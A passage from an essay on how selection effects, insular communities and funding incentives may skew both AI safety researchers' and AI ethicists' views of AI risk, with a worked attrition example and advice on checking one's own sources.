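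The community's distance from universities raises a related worry. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem got rid of academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths, such as having strangers check your work. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations in some substance. Only one person coded the sample, and it is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, this criticism is more useful than saying that the researchers all know each other, because it identifies what their evidence lacks and how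 somebody could supply it.

### Who is left after five arguments

People who worry about AI sometimes say that those who have studied the arguments most closely tend to share their worry. Field found a weak positive association between concern and familiarity with safety research. The economist Philip Trammell has described how such agreement could arise even if the arguments were poor. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Noosphere89 (2025) quotes his account and applies it to AI risk.

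Trammell supposes that people hear a first round of arguments for a surprising claim. How compelling an argument seems to someone depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance. Those who aren't impressed leave. The others state their remaining objections, hear a second round of arguments in reply, and again stay or leave. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the deeper arguments are those whom the earlier ones happened to persuade.

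An example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 newcomers meet the case for some claim, and 100 of them are inclined to agree with it. After each argument, an inclined person leaves with probability 0.1, and anyone else leaves with probability 0.5. The expected numbers left are:

| Arguments heard | Inclined to agree | Others | Inclined share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
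| 1 | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| 3 | 73 | 113 | 39% |
| 5 | 59 | 28 | 68% |
| 10 | 35 | 1 | 97.5% |

After five arguments, people who were inclined to agree from the start make up 68 per cent of those left. A clear majority of those who studied the claim therefore accept it, even if the arguments changed nobody's mind, and the result is the same whether the arguments are good or bad.

The table therefore doesn't show that the arguments are bad. If they were excellent, though, more of the other newcomers would presumably stay. If those newcomers left with probability 0.2 after each argument, about 354 of the original 1,000 would hear all five, compared with 87 in the table. Most of those who finished might agree in both cases, so the proportion who left is better evidence of the arguments' quality than the agreement of those who stayed. It is still only a rough guide, since people also leave because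 they are busy or dislike the company. Noosphere89 also quotes an online remark by another writer, 1a3orn, that an abrasive author can put people off reading him and then boast that nobody can refute his arguments.

Long arguments can also mislead believers. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each person accepts each step with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Only about a third of people will accept all five, but whichever step a sceptic rejects, four people in five accept it. Believers may therefore come to see every objection as eccentric, even though most people reject the conclusion.

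The forecaster Nuño Sempere makes a similar complaint about the arguments themselves. He argues that a small and able community has worked hard to find reasons to expect disaster from AI, that nobody has worked as hard to find reasons not to, and that life in the community reinforces the conclusion. If he is right, a newcomer who reads everything will still get a one-sided selection, much as Anna did from the owner's advocate. Trammell's account suggests how this could happen without anyone meaning to deceive, because the people best placed to rebut the later arguments have mostly left the discussion.

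Raemon, commenting on Noosphere89's post, replies to this kind of suspicion. He says he was slow to accept the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever arguments persuading him of something false. Over four years, he was persuaded partly by reading the critics, who mostly didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 agrees that bad criticism is some evidence for the arguments but thinks selection makes it weak evidence. That seems right, because a critic who left after the first argument will look ill-informed to anyone who has heard all five, whether or not the case is sound. But Raemon handled the suspicion the right way, by reading what each side had written and judging it. He also says some more recent critics have engaged with most of the real points, though they haven't persuaded him that the risk is small.

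The best remedy would be to pick people at random and have them hear all the arguments. Trammell expects most would not be persuaded. The adversarial collaboration came closer to this remedy than most studies because it paid sceptics to keep going, but its participants were not a random sample, and neither are the people who stay on a forum because they like what they read there.

### The same charge against the sceptics

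People who dismiss AI risk also have their own circles. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) makes the same charge against AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present-day harms such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy. Häggström, a mathematician, sympathizes mainly with AI safety. After setting out the case for existential risk, he observes that the AI ethicists who call it a distraction rarely explain what is wrong with the case, and that the explanations they do give tend to fail. He infers that they lack good arguments and looks for psychological reasons why they dismiss the risk.

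Häggström at least considers the arguments before the psychology. But people who keep quiet about an argument may still have an answer to it. If Trammell is right, those who find the first step unconvincing leave early and write about something else. Häggström's typical example of a weak reply comes from a panel debate in which he was the opponent, and panel debates are a poor place to find a field's best arguments. His explanation also wouldn't apply to sceptics such as the superforecasters, who gave their reasons at length.

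Money provides another explanation. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Burrell and Metcalf argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. A computer scientist whose career depends on the industry might well prefer not to believe that its products could kill everyone. But a company can also gain from talk of danger if it makes the products sound powerful. Since financial interest could explain either opinion, it gives you little reason to discount one more than the other. You would have to know how it had influenced a particular person, and you still wouldn't know whether her argument was sound.

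AI ethics offers a parallel because one of its critics has explained in detail how institutions could tilt a whole field. In *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics*, Königs (2025) traces the field's gloomy tone to three features. Most philosophers start from an unsolved problem, such as what makes an act wrong, but AI ethicists are expected to comment on new technologies. An unwritten rule prevents them from simply reporting that a technology does good. They also have to publish and win grants to keep their jobs. Königs thinks reviewers would find it normal for a paper to raise a new worry about ChatGPT, but odd for one to argue that it is good for educational justice because it gives everyone cheap access to learning, even if that were true.

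Königs admits that the unwritten rule is partly conjecture. He finds it plausible because a paper about a problem gives readers a reason to act, while one about a benefit only gives them a reason to be pleased. Even if every paper were accurate and no one were dishonest or lived in a closed circle, someone who read them all would still get too dark an impression of AI, because nobody had written the papers about its benefits.

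He deliberately doesn't work through the field's individual worries. That method fits his main conclusion, that we should be sceptical of the overall picture, because the picture depends on what researchers chose to write about. He also says the field exaggerates the harms it does discuss. The incentives give us some reason to expect this, but to show that a paper on biased hiring software exaggerates, someone has to read the paper and examine the software. The same limit applies to anyone who uses the funding and friendships of AI safety researchers to explain their pessimism.

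### When the narrow circle is yours

Living in a bubble feels like being well informed. Anna won't notice which engineers she never hears from, and if she met most of her colleagues through friends who trusted the dam, she may mistake their agreement for confirmation. This is easier for her to check than bias in her own reasoning. She can go through the last ten people she consulted about the dam and ask how she found each of them, and whether she would have heard from them if they had disagreed with her.

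People who left a debate early are a neglected source, because they can say better than anyone who stayed which argument put them off. Someone who has spent years on AI safety forums could ask a few former readers where they stopped and why, then re-examine that step before the later ones. Someone who gave up on the subject after one bad article could ask a person she respects on the other side which argument she should have read instead. If there is nobody on the other side whose recommendation she would trust, that distrust may be a problem in addition to the bubble.
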